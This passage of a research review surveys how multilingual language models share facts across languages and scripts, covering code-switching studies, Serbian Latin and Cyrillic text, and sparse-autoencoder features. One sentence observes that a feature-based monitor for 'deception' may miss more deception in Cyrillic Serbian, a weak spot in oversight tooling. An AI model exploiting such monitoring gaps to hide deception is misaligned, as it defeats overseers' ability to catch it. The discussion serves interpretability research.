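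Names are part of the difficulty. When Bandarkar and colleagues began a model's reasoning with the question's key name in its original script, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points for questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points for the rest. This gain is small compared with the script effect. Rare names may also have no standard spelling in another script, which would make some translated questions ambiguous regardless of how the model stores its facts.

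### A wrong answer does not prove a separate copy

In the small models, poor recall went together with separate representations, but larger models can fail in other ways. *Lost in Multilinguality* traces an error in LLaMA 2, which answered "Toronto" to a Chinese question about the capital of Canada. The middle layers had already produced *Ottawa*, in English, and the error arose when the model converted the answer into Chinese. The paper reports that a shortcut around the final layers improved both accuracy and consistency between languages.

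Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that many cross-lingual errors reflect low confidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, in languages other than Hindi, when an organisation known from a Hindi source was founded, and its answers scattered around the correct year, 1992. If the model could use the fact only in Hindi, it would have had to guess blindly in the other languages. They then combined ten answers to each question in every language. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the combined answers in the source language and the other languages were no further apart than correct answers usually are.

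These results are strong evidence against complete separation in the five leading models that Piratla and colleagues tested. Partial separation is still possible, since a weak link between two forms could also produce answers that are right on average but uncertain. The researchers measured only the models' answers, so they could not tell a weak link from a shared fact that is hard to retrieve.

### Removing facts from the Persian data

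*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tests transfer with 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. The researchers further trained a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing different amounts of evidence for these facts. The model then chose between the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%.

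| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | On facts it got right in English | On facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
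| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The fourth row is the best measure of transfer. In Persian, the model scored 15.5 points higher on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong in English, compared with a gap of 3.4 points for the model without Persian training. Some knowledge did transfer, but much less than 39.9% suggests, because the model without Persian training scored 27.5% on the same measure. The last row rules out the smaller amount of text as the cause of the drop.

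Removing every sentence about Einstein also removes his name in Persian script, which could make the link to English unusually hard to form. Adding neutral sentences restored the name without the facts, but accuracy fell further. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* suggests that the model built a shallow, Persian-only representation of the name, or that the repetitive sentences harmed the model in general.

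Facts about Persian figures barely transferred from English to Persian. Of those the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 25.0% correctly in Persian, compared with 41.5% for other facts. This may be because the facts were rare in English rather than because they are closely tied to Persian text. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English data, compared with 196,000 times for the others, and the model's English accuracy on these facts was about chance, so it had almost nothing to transfer. Separating the two explanations would require facts that are equally common in English but differ in how unevenly the two languages cover them.

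### When answers should differ by language

Sometimes the language of a question is good evidence about the right answer. Someone who asks for the emergency number in Korean probably doesn't want "911". Han, Agrawal and Briakou (*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, 2025) tested what happens to such answers when developers make a model handle different languages more similarly. They applied four alignment methods to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in six languages. One set of questions had the same answer everywhere, and the other asked about local customs and facts. The researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the local questions so that only the language indicated the country.

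All four methods improved average accuracy on the universal questions and lowered it on the local ones. For example, training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. Han and colleagues found that adjusting the middle layers worked best for universal knowledge, and adjusting deeper layers for local knowledge. Doing both at once gave a better balance, but some of the local loss remained.

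Language is only a rough guide to place. The test counted Spain's answer as correct for Spanish, but that answer would be wrong for a user in Mexico. Two scripts of one language give even less reason for different answers. Serbia's emergency numbers, for example, are the same in Latin and Cyrillic. A model still has to track the script to reply in the same one.

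## Text that switches between forms

Writers who know two languages often mix them, which is called code-switching. It can be word-level, as in *Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas*, where Dutch words replace *town*, *the*, *US* and *state*. It can also be sentence-level, as in *Iemand voor schut zetten. To put someone to shame is to insult someone.* Both examples come from the training data of Rooryck and colleagues.

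A mixed sentence puts words from two languages in the same contexts. *Dorp* comes after *is a* and before *Arkansas*, just as *town* would in an English sentence. A model that treats the two words alike can therefore use what it learned from *town* to predict the rest of the sentence. In the PMI toy example, this kind of mixing quickly brought the vectors of two forms together. Switching languages only between sentences mixes them less finely, but a Dutch sentence can still help the model predict the English one after it.

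### How much mixed text the web contains

Even corpora that nobody designed to be bilingual contain some mixed text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for it in the training data of PaLM, a Google model that could translate although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. They found that 1.4% of passages combined English with another language and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. These translations amounted to more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. The number of passages with translations in a language correlated strongly (0.94) with the amount of ordinary text in that language.

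Little of this text was code-switching in the everyday sense. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, Briakou and colleagues found only 10 in which people switched languages in conversation. Another 40 contained translations or loosely related content, 24 had unrelated text in the two languages, and 21 cited names or references in the original language. The other five were detection errors.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar amount of mixed text, about 2% of documents, in web text that paired English with German, Spanish or French, but classed 72% of the mixed text as code-switching. Much of the difference comes from its definition of code-switching, which includes quotations, foreign terms and any other related content that isn't a translation.

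The share of mixed text also depends heavily on the main language. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.4% of the documents in a large English collection contain Chinese, while about half of the documents in a Chinese collection contain English. Much of that English consists of names such as *Microsoft*.

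### Switching on purpose

Rooryck and colleagues tested whether switching causes models to unify languages. They began with 100 million words, a third each in English, Dutch and Chinese. For the switched corpus, they had a large language model rewrite one third of the documents with word-level switches and another third with sentence-level switches, and left the last third unchanged. The comparison corpus contained the same documents entirely in their original languages.

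They trained models of about 98 million parameters on each corpus in two orders. The shuffled order mixed all kinds of document throughout training. The curriculum order made ten passes over the word-level third, then ten over the sentence-level third, then ten over the single-language third. Four further corpora were controls. They ran each of the eight conditions eight times with different random seeds.

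The retrieval columns below give the percentage of 997 sentences whose translation ranked first, averaged over layers 6 to 11. Guessing would score 0.1%.

| Training text | Order | English–Dutch retrieval | English–Chinese retrieval | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | Shuffled | 78.5 | 5.4 | 46.44 |
| Single-language | Curriculum | 79.0 | 5.5 | 46.36 |
| Switched | Shuffled | 88.8 | 65.5 | 46.55 |
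| Switched | Curriculum | 87.5 | 61.4 | 46.72 |
| Word-level switches only | Shuffled | 85.5 | 48.1 | 46.59 |
| Sentence-level switches only | Shuffled | 86.1 | 46.6 | 46.70 |
| Some documents followed by a translation | Shuffled | 86.0 | 25.3 | 46.56 |
| Random foreign words | Shuffled | 76.2 | 4.2 | 46.08 |

Under the curriculum, switching raised English–Chinese retrieval from 5.5% to 61.4% and Dutch–Chinese retrieval from 4.5% to 52.5%. English and Dutch, which share a script and many similar words, were already well aligned without switching.

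The unswitched models did better than their 5.5% score suggests. The correct Chinese sentence had a median rank of 105 out of 997, compared with about 499 for guessing. English and Chinese already corresponded loosely in these models, and switching made the correspondence much more precise.

The alignment also lasted. Retrieval improved during the two switching stages of the curriculum and held up through the ten passes over single-language documents that followed. The 61.4% was measured after those passes. This matters because developers usually want a model that writes in one language at a time.

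Alignment spread to words that the rewriting model had never switched. Rooryck and colleagues took 1,102 matched pairs of switched and never-switched words and ranked each word's correct translation among similar candidates. Training on switched text raised the median rank by 6.4 percentile points for switched words and by 4.5 for never-switched ones. However, "never switched" refers only to the word-level third, so some of these words may have appeared next to a translated sentence in the sentence-level third.

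### Why random foreign words don't work

The random-word control tests whether putting two languages side by side is enough to improve retrieval between them. In a third of the documents, Rooryck and colleagues replaced about 35% of the words of three or more letters with random words from another language (in Chinese documents, they inserted the words instead). For example, one English sentence became *Transduction is a wisselkoersen term*, where *wisselkoersen* is Dutch for "exchange rates". English–Chinese retrieval was 4.2%, slightly lower than with no mixing, compared with 48.1% for word-level switching in the same share of documents.

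A randomly inserted word occurs with any given neighbour about as often as chance predicts, so the words around it provide no information about its meaning. The control also bears on the earlier suggestion that models keep cloned languages apart because the form of a text predicts which vocabulary comes next. Random insertions make the next word's language harder to predict, much as real switching does, but they produced no alignment, so making the form less predictable is not sufficient to align the languages.

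This control doesn't separate meaning from grammar, because a random word is usually wrong in both. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the rewriting model, which learned to translate by training on far more than 100 million words. Each correct switch adds a little of that knowledge to the training text. Appending full translations adds similar knowledge but gave only 25.3%, so placing a translated word or sentence within the original text seems to matter too.

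### Small gains on benchmarks

Benchmark scores improved very little by comparison. Under the curriculum, switching raised the average from 46.36 to 46.72, mostly on tasks that involved further training. This was the only significant difference among the four main conditions after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.016). The same switched models did not significantly outperform models trained on shuffled single-language text (p = 0.41), the more natural choice for a developer not using switched text.

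We can infer little about transfer between languages from the size of this gain. For all but one of the tasks that involved further training, Rooryck and colleagues trained and tested the model in the same language, so a model with a separate copy of each concept for each language could do well. They did not train a model on a task in English and then test it in Chinese.

### Swapping words with a dictionary

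A second study at the same scale had much worse results for Chinese. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) trained English–Dutch and English–Chinese models and swapped about 10% of the words for dictionary translations. They compared fixed with declining rates of switching, and swapping words at random positions with swapping only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

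English-to-Dutch retrieval rose from 13.9% to between 17.2% and 30.5%, with the simplest method (a fixed rate and random positions) doing best. English-to-Chinese retrieval fell from 5.6% to below 3% with every method. Chinese grammar accuracy dropped from 76% to about 55% on a test where guessing scores 50%.

The quality of the swaps is a likely reason. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn built their dictionary from film subtitles, matched Chinese one character at a time, and always inserted the most frequent translation regardless of context. They suggest that such noise does more harm when the languages are less alike. Rooryck and colleagues inserted random words, which lowered the score on the same kind of grammar test by only about 3.5 points, perhaps because the insertions left the original Chinese characters in place.

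The two studies also looked at different parts of the model. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn averaged the embeddings of each sentence's tokens, while Rooryck and colleagues used layers 6 to 11 and found that switching had little effect on the embeddings. This difference might hide an improvement in English–Chinese alignment, but it can't explain the loss of Chinese grammar. The results don't rule out a benefit for distant languages, but they show that poor switching can damage a model.

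### A scarce language in a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. In one run, they replaced every document that mixed the two languages with an unmixed one. Chinese perplexity rose to 66.0, compared with 40.5 when they replaced the same number of unmixed documents. Average accuracy on two Chinese benchmarks fell from 37.9% to 32.8%.

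Some of the rise in perplexity may instead have come from the model seeing too little Chinese text with Latin letters in it. Removing mixed documents eliminated about half of the original Chinese ones, including most of those with foreign names and technical terms. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia, where such names are common.

They then put back one type of natural switching at a time. Text that replaced the original wording generally helped more than text that repeated it in brackets, and whole sentences with a bracketed translation helped least. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from the Chinese when the English beside it has the same meaning. This would also help explain why paired text helped so little with two or four artificial forms.

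Next, they used translation models to insert Chinese words into English documents. Adding 100 million tokens of Chinese this way raised average accuracy on Chinese benchmarks from 41.4% to 43.1%. Adding 2 billion tokens from ordinary Chinese documents, 20 times as many, raised it to 43.0%. But perplexity on Chinese (lower is better) was 38.5 with the inserted words and 29.0 with the ordinary documents, so the switched text taught the model much less about how Chinese is written.

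Switching in the other direction, by inserting English into the scarce Chinese documents, helped until it had added about 300 million English tokens. By then it had altered more than 60% of the Chinese sentences, and accuracy dropped with further switching.

Wang and colleagues also ran a transfer test, which the smaller studies lack. They fine-tuned two models on an entailment task in English only and tested them in Chinese. The model with 2 billion tokens of inserted Chinese scored 70.8%, and the one with 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese scored 67.3%. Their English scores were almost the same, so switching improved transfer to Chinese.

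### PreAlign and the transfer of facts

In *PREALIGN*, an earlier method, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to give translated words similar representations in every layer. During the main training, they swapped 5% of words for their translations to keep the languages aligned.

They switched words only in the input, so when the input is *He plays the Klavier well*, the training target for the German word is still *piano*. This way, the model doesn't learn to write German in the middle of an English sentence. In models trained on English and a clone, this reduced the share of English outputs containing clone tokens from 4.17% to 0.02%.

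Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of the clone. The models read invented facts in English and then picked the correct one of four statements in the clone, so guessing would score 25%.

| Training method | Perplexity on the clone | Accuracy on facts read in English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.6 | 26.5% |
| Switching only | 19.7 | 30.2% |
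| Early alignment only | 17.1 | 85.7% |
| Both | 16.5 | 90.3% |

Switching alone helped the model predict the clone but hardly helped facts transfer. It mainly slowed the drift of matching embeddings after the early alignment. Aligning only the most frequent quarter of the words and keeping the switching still gave 80.2%, which suggests the effect spreads to other words.

Gaber and colleagues found a similar result with real languages. They randomly swapped English and Arabic words during training, varying the share of mixed documents and the swap rate within them, but their fact-transfer score rose only from 0.9 to 2.2 out of 100. Neither group used fluent switching like that of Rooryck and colleagues, who did not test whether facts transferred. Fluent switching might therefore help facts transfer, but a retrieval score of 61% is not evidence that it does.

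### Whether models need mixed text at all

Shao and colleagues conclude that mixed text matters a lot for translation but little for most other cross-language tasks. They trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters, four for each language pair, on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. For each pair, they trained one model on all the web text, one on only the single-language text, one on the single-language text plus the translated documents, and one on the single-language text plus the switched documents. The table shows the models' translation scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

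| Direction | All web text | No mixed documents | Translations restored | Switched text restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

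Shao and colleagues report that removing the mixed 2% of documents cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8 and restoring the translations brought it back to 20.2. Restoring the switched text, which was about five times as plentiful, brought it only to 12.4. (The last three averages are lower than the means of the rows above, which are 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8.) Switched text made no difference in the German directions but added 3 to 8 points in the Spanish and French ones, so it contributed more than their summary suggests.

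Part of the loss came from answering in the wrong language. Without mixed documents, the English–German model produced German in 43.6% of cases, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on all the text. But even its German outputs scored 7.7, against 17.4.

Scores on the other tests changed much less. When the passage was in one language and the question and answer in another, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. Scores on a second cross-language question test did not fall, and among the reasoning and comprehension tests, some scores rose and others fell. Most of the reasoning and comprehension tests stay within one language, so a model trained on 60 billion tokens in each language could do well on them without any transfer.

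The internal measurements are stronger evidence that the languages remained connected. At layer 12, removing mixed text lowered sentence retrieval only from 93.7% to 92.5%, but lowered word retrieval from 68.7% to 55.1%. The model still represented whole sentences similarly across languages, but matched individual words less accurately.

Model size may change the result for translation. When Briakou and colleagues removed translated text from the training data of 1-billion-parameter models, the BLEU score for translation into English from the best-represented languages fell from 12.5 to 5.1. In 8-billion-parameter models, it fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Shao and colleagues trained no models larger than 1.35 billion parameters.

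### Do the findings conflict?

Wang and colleagues call switching crucial, while Shao and colleagues find that most abilities survive without it. Differences in their training data could explain this. Shao and colleagues used plenty of text in each of English, German, Spanish and French, which share an alphabet and many tokens that can link the languages. Wang and colleagues used English and a small amount of Chinese, which share little, so any link between the two could help their model more. Rooryck and colleagues found the same contrast within a single experiment on small models, where sentence retrieval without switching was 79% for English–Dutch and 5.5% for English–Chinese.

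Two studies also appear to conflict over which kind of mixed text works better, but they used "switching" to mean different things and measured different outcomes. Rooryck and colleagues found that switching did more than appended translations to align sentences, while Shao and colleagues found that translations had a far larger effect than switching. Rooryck and colleagues switched languages by inserting translations of the original words, so the surrounding text showed what each foreign word meant. Shao and colleagues counted a document as switched only if neither language's text translated the other's. The difference in outcomes also matters because a model can place two sentences close together without being able to produce one from the other.

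A direct comparison would use equal amounts of natural switching, inserted translations and paired documents, for both a similar and a distant pair of languages. It would measure retrieval, translation and the transfer of planted facts in every model, which none of these studies did.

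## Languages written in two scripts

Clones are artificial, and real language pairs differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in form. Serbian avoids both problems because people routinely write the same words in either of its two scripts. Conversion from Cyrillic to Latin is exact, and the reverse has only a few exceptions, which arise because Latin script writes three of the thirty Cyrillic letters as pairs. For example, *nj* usually stands for *њ*, but in *injekcija* ("injection") it stands for *н* followed by *ј*. A short list of such words is enough to handle the exceptions.

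To a model, Serbian is therefore much like two clones with a few anchors, such as digits, punctuation and brand names in Latin letters. Unlike in the clone experiments, nobody set the form ratio, and it is hard to determine.

### How much text each script has

In a March 2026 study, Karne describes the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life, but gives no source. In a June study, Karne cites a 2016 estimate from Serbia's internet domain registry that 70% of usage is in Latin script. Neither figure is a count of training text.

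Counts from open web corpora seem to show more Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset for training language models, lists 2.86 billion words of Cyrillic Serbian, while Latin Serbian isn't among its 80 largest entries. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists 2.5 billion words of Cyrillic Serbian.

Much of the missing Latin text is probably labelled as another language. Programs that sort web pages by language often mistake Latin Serbian for Bosnian or Croatian, whose speakers can mostly understand it. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested FineWeb2's program on three sets of Latin Serbian texts, and it recognised 32%, 24% and 4% of the texts, respectively. The 4% comes from texts that another program had already misclassified, so they were probably harder than average.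 The program behind a later HPLT release had no category for Latin Serbian, and Fedorova and colleagues report that half of the "Bosnian" text in that release was Latin Serbian.

FineWeb2 has the same suspicious pattern, with 9.1 billion words of "Bosnian", over three times its Serbian total. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues collected text mainly from national web domains such as .rs and .ba and found more Serbian (3.7 billion words) than Bosnian (1.0 billion).

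Their corpora allow a rough correction. Serbian makes up 46% of the 8.0 billion words they collected in Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin. If it also makes up 46% of the 18.6 billion words labelled Serbian, Croatian or Bosnian in FineWeb2, then FineWeb2 has 8.6 billion Serbian words, a third of them in Cyrillic. This is close to the registry's estimate, but it assumes that two very different crawls contain the same mix of languages. An exact count is possible because the catalogue entry by Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2026) lists a script label for every Serbian document in the collection.

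The balance of scripts across the whole group of languages may affect a model more than the balance within Serbian, because Croatian and Bosnian text can teach it most of what it needs to read Latin Serbian. Across the group, FineWeb2 holds 15.7 billion words in Latin script and 2.9 billion in Cyrillic, or about 85/15. This ratio doesn't depend on telling Serbian from Bosnian. Similar web text would therefore give models much more Latin than Cyrillic, even though Serbian readers use both scripts daily.

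### The same sentence in both scripts

For the March study, Karne wrote 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne translated them into Cyrillic Serbian with Google's translation service, then converted the result to Latin script with a fixed rule. Karne ran the sentences through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token. Averaged over the models, the Jaccard overlap of active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

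Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does, but in the results for each model, this holds only for the larger models.

| Model size | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, same script | Paraphrase, other script | Unrelated, other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
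| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script altered the features more than rewording did. The two effects were about equal in the 1-billion-parameter model, and rewording had the larger effect in models with 4 billion or more parameters.

The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 also understates the change, because the overlap between unrelated sentences halved from the smallest model to the largest. One correction is to subtract the unrelated overlap from the measured overlap, then divide by the largest value that difference could have had. By this measure, sharing rises from 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.56 in the largest.

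The third and fourth columns give a second estimate of the effect of script. Changing the script of a paraphrase lowers its overlap with the original sentence by 0.12 in the smallest model but only 0.03 in the largest. Karne points out that a model is unlikely to have read a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other, so memorised pairs can't easily explain the overlap between them.

In the largest model, the active features of unrelated Serbian sentences overlapped by about 0.21, whether or not the sentences were in the same script. If many of those features only marked the script, unrelated sentences in the same script would overlap more than those in different scripts. But the same sentence written in both scripts fell well short of full overlap. The features that differ between the two versions therefore seem to depend on the particular sentence, and some may represent its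 content.

### How far the result can be trusted

Thirty sentences is a small sample, and the average difference between changing the script and rewording is only 0.04. The June study repeated the test in the 27-billion-parameter model with 300 professionally translated sentences, at every layer. Average overlap was 0.73 for a change of script, 0.63 for a change of wording, and 0.50 for a change from Serbian to Russian. However, Karne measured the effect of wording in English and the effect of script in Serbian, so the first two figures aren't directly comparable. The higher overlap for script than for wording is much less clear in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where overlap across scripts averaged 0.48 and overlap between paraphrases ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the layer.

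Both studies read the features only at the last token. The sentences in the June study generally end in a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts, so the comparison is probably made at a token that both versions share. The representation at a full stop carries information about the sentence before it, but the result may not hold at *knjigu* and *књигу* themselves. When Karne averaged over all tokens, script still had the smallest effect, but the overlap varied erratically between layers.

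Neither study tested whether the model uses the shared features, but a study of smaller, older models suggests that incomplete sharing hurts performance. *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) fine-tuned several models to answer questions in Serbian, once in each script. All of them did better in Latin. The gap was widest for BERTić, a model trained on Serbian and its closest relatives, whose share of exactly correct answers was 18 percentage points higher in Latin. If BERTić had represented the scripts identically, the choice of script should have made almost no difference. According to the paper, BERTić did worse in Cyrillic because it was trained on much less Cyrillic text and its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was too small to cover the script well. The multilingual models were also trained on Russian, which gave them more Cyrillic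 tokens.

### Features that miss one script

The June study also examined individual features. Researchers usually identify a feature by its label, a short description that a language model writes after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should respond to a sentence about an Olympic athlete in any language or script.

Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those whose labels described content. Karne then checked whether each feature was also active on a rewording of the English, the original Russian sentence, and the two Serbian versions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive, at the four layers with published labels.

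| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses per Latin miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English, averaged over the two scripts. This overstates the difference between the languages, because Karne chose features that had already responded to the same content in English and Russian. Karne notes that the comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since no Serbian text was used to choose the features. Features missed Cyrillic Serbian more often than Latin Serbian in every topic category, and the difference is statistically clear at the three deeper layers.

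Features sometimes miss a sentence in only one Serbian script, and which script they miss varies. The "Olympic athletes" feature responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic, while a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin.

Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label didn't describe. Those misses weren't failures to recognise the labelled concept, and they show that the labels are incomplete even before the script changes. A feature could also stop activating in Cyrillic while a more general one takes over, which would leave the model's understanding intact. The practical risk is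 that an auditor who monitors a model using a feature labelled "deception", to use Karne's example, might overlook more deception in Cyrillic, because the label doesn't indicate that the feature is less reliable there.

Karne suggests that features work best in the forms a model has read most. Averaged over layers, the miss rate rises as a form's expected share of web text falls, from English (10.1%) through Russian (15.3%) and Latin Serbian (22.2%) to Cyrillic Serbian (26.1%). But the number of tokens per word rises in the same order, from 1.24 in English to 1.88, 1.98 and 2.26. A model must piece Cyrillic Serbian words together from smaller fragments, and this alone could make a feature less reliable. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but did not report the same check for missed features. The two explanations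 are hard to separate in a trained model because tokenisers split forms into more pieces when they are rare.

### Why balance is a poor explanation

Corpus counts suggest that Serbian web text is split unevenly between the two scripts, so equal use may not explain why Gemma unifies them. Google has not published the language shares in Gemma's training data, but all the Gemma models were probably trained on the two scripts in roughly similar proportions, so the studies do not compare different ratios.

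The clone experiments would even predict the opposite, since two equal clones shared very little even in large models, and an uneven ratio increased sharing in small ones. If Gemma read the scripts in a ratio of about 85/15, its high overlap fits those results, but several other differences could explain it equally well:

- **Anchors.** The scripts share digits and punctuation, and a small number of shared tokens was enough for facts to transfer between copies of English.
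- **Paired text.** Serbian Wikipedia shows any article in either script at the click of a button, so a web crawler may collect the same page twice.
- **Related languages.** Gemma also read Croatian in Latin script and Russian in Cyrillic. A model that has linked those two languages has an indirect link between the Serbian scripts.
- **The measure.** Karne measured feature overlap, not the transfer of facts, which nobody has tested between Gemma's two Serbian scripts.

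Content may also differ between the scripts. Fedorova and colleagues note that Latin script is widely used in non-governmental and private communication, so Cyrillic text may contain a larger share of official documents. The script would then help a model predict the subject, and Blum and colleagues found that this kind of link encourages splitting. The corpora of Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues label each document's script, genre and topic, so researchers could measure how well script predicts the other two. Karne's test sentences can't reveal this imbalance, because they have the same content in both scripts.

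### Other languages with two scripts

Other digraphic languages, and pairs of closely related ones, offer very different ratios. The word counts below come from FineWeb2.

| Language or pair | More common script | Less common script | Share of the less common | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbek | Latin, 687 million | Cyrillic, 545 million | 44% | Age of texts and writers |
| Hindi and Urdu | Devanagari, 11.2 billion | Arabic, 2.7 billion | 20% | Formal vocabulary, country, religion |
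| Persian and Tajik | Arabic, 39.7 billion | Cyrillic, 0.4 billion | 1% | Country, Russian loanwords |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic, 1.9 billion | Arabic or Latin, not among the 80 largest | Unknown | Country |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi, 523 million | Arabic, not among the 80 largest | Unknown | Country, religion |

Uzbek has the most even split between scripts, though the ratio depends on the unit. Cyrillic makes up 58% of the total by disk space, because a Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes and most Latin letters take up one. A reported form ratio therefore needs a unit, and the number of tokens is the most relevant one for a model.

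In most of these cases, the script changes together with something else. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and everyday words, but Hindi takes its formal vocabulary mainly from Sanskrit, and Urdu mainly from Persian and Arabic. Written Urdu also usually leaves out short vowels, so no simple rule converts it letter by letter into Devanagari. According to Karne's summary of earlier work, transfer between the two scripts is possible but imperfect, partly because of these differences. We therefore can't infer from imperfect transfer between Hindi and Urdu how much of the loss is due to script. Even if the scripts could be converted perfectly, Hindi and Urdu texts would still differ in how much they cover Indian and Pakistani subjects.

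FineWeb2 combines simplified and traditional Chinese characters in its total of 544 billion words for Mandarin. Many characters are identical in the two systems, so the forms have far more anchors than the Serbian scripts do. Conversion isn't one to one, since simplified *发* stands for both traditional *發* ("send out") and *髮* ("hair"). Mainland China and Taiwan also use different words for many modern things, such as software.

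Comparing such languages can't isolate how the ratio of training text between scripts affects sharing. If a model shared more between Uzbek's two scripts than between Persian and Tajik, the cause could be Uzbek's even ratio, its closer match in vocabulary, or the difference in total text.

### An experiment that would isolate the ratio

A cleaner test would use a single language and set the ratio of the two scripts artificially. Researchers could take the 3.7 billion words of Serbian that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collected and convert everything to Latin script, as *Serbian Web Corpus PDRS 1.0* did with all its Cyrillic texts. They could then convert randomly chosen documents back to Cyrillic and train a separate model on each of several mixtures, such as 50/50, 70/30, 90/10 and 99/1.

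As in the clone experiments, random assignment would keep the content balanced and, once duplicates are removed, leave no paired text and very little mixing. A tokeniser trained on a 90/10 mixture would split Cyrillic words into more pieces. The researchers could avoid this by building a Latin vocabulary and adding a Cyrillic copy of every entry, so that *knjigu* and *књигу* always split at the same points. To measure how much anchors contribute, they could have the two scripts share tokens for digits and punctuation in one set of runs and use separate ones in another.

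In these mixtures, a smaller share of Cyrillic also means less Cyrillic text. A second series should therefore keep Cyrillic at 370 million words, the amount in the 90/10 mixture, and vary only the amount of Latin text. A third could use the 50/50 ratio but assign documents to scripts by topic, for example with all the sports news in Cyrillic, to compare the effect of content balance with that of the ratio.

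Feature overlap would be a poor main measure because each model would need its own autoencoder, and the autoencoders could cause part of any difference. Sentence retrieval, token efficiency in both scripts, and recall of invented facts planted in only one script would be easier to compare. If the clone results apply to natural text, the 90/10 model should recall more of the planted facts in the other script than the 50/50 model. If a few shared tokens are enough to link the scripts, this recall should be high at every ratio in the runs with shared digits and punctuation, and fall when each script has its own versions of those tokens.

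## Romanised text from everyday messaging

Hindi also has two written forms in daily use, but only the Devanagari form has standard spelling, whereas both of Serbian's scripts do. On phones, many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters and spell each word roughly as it sounds. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai et al., 2025) quotes a message to an Indian health service, *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, which asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The writer uses the English word *month* and spells the Hindi word for "what" in two ways, *kya* and *ky*.

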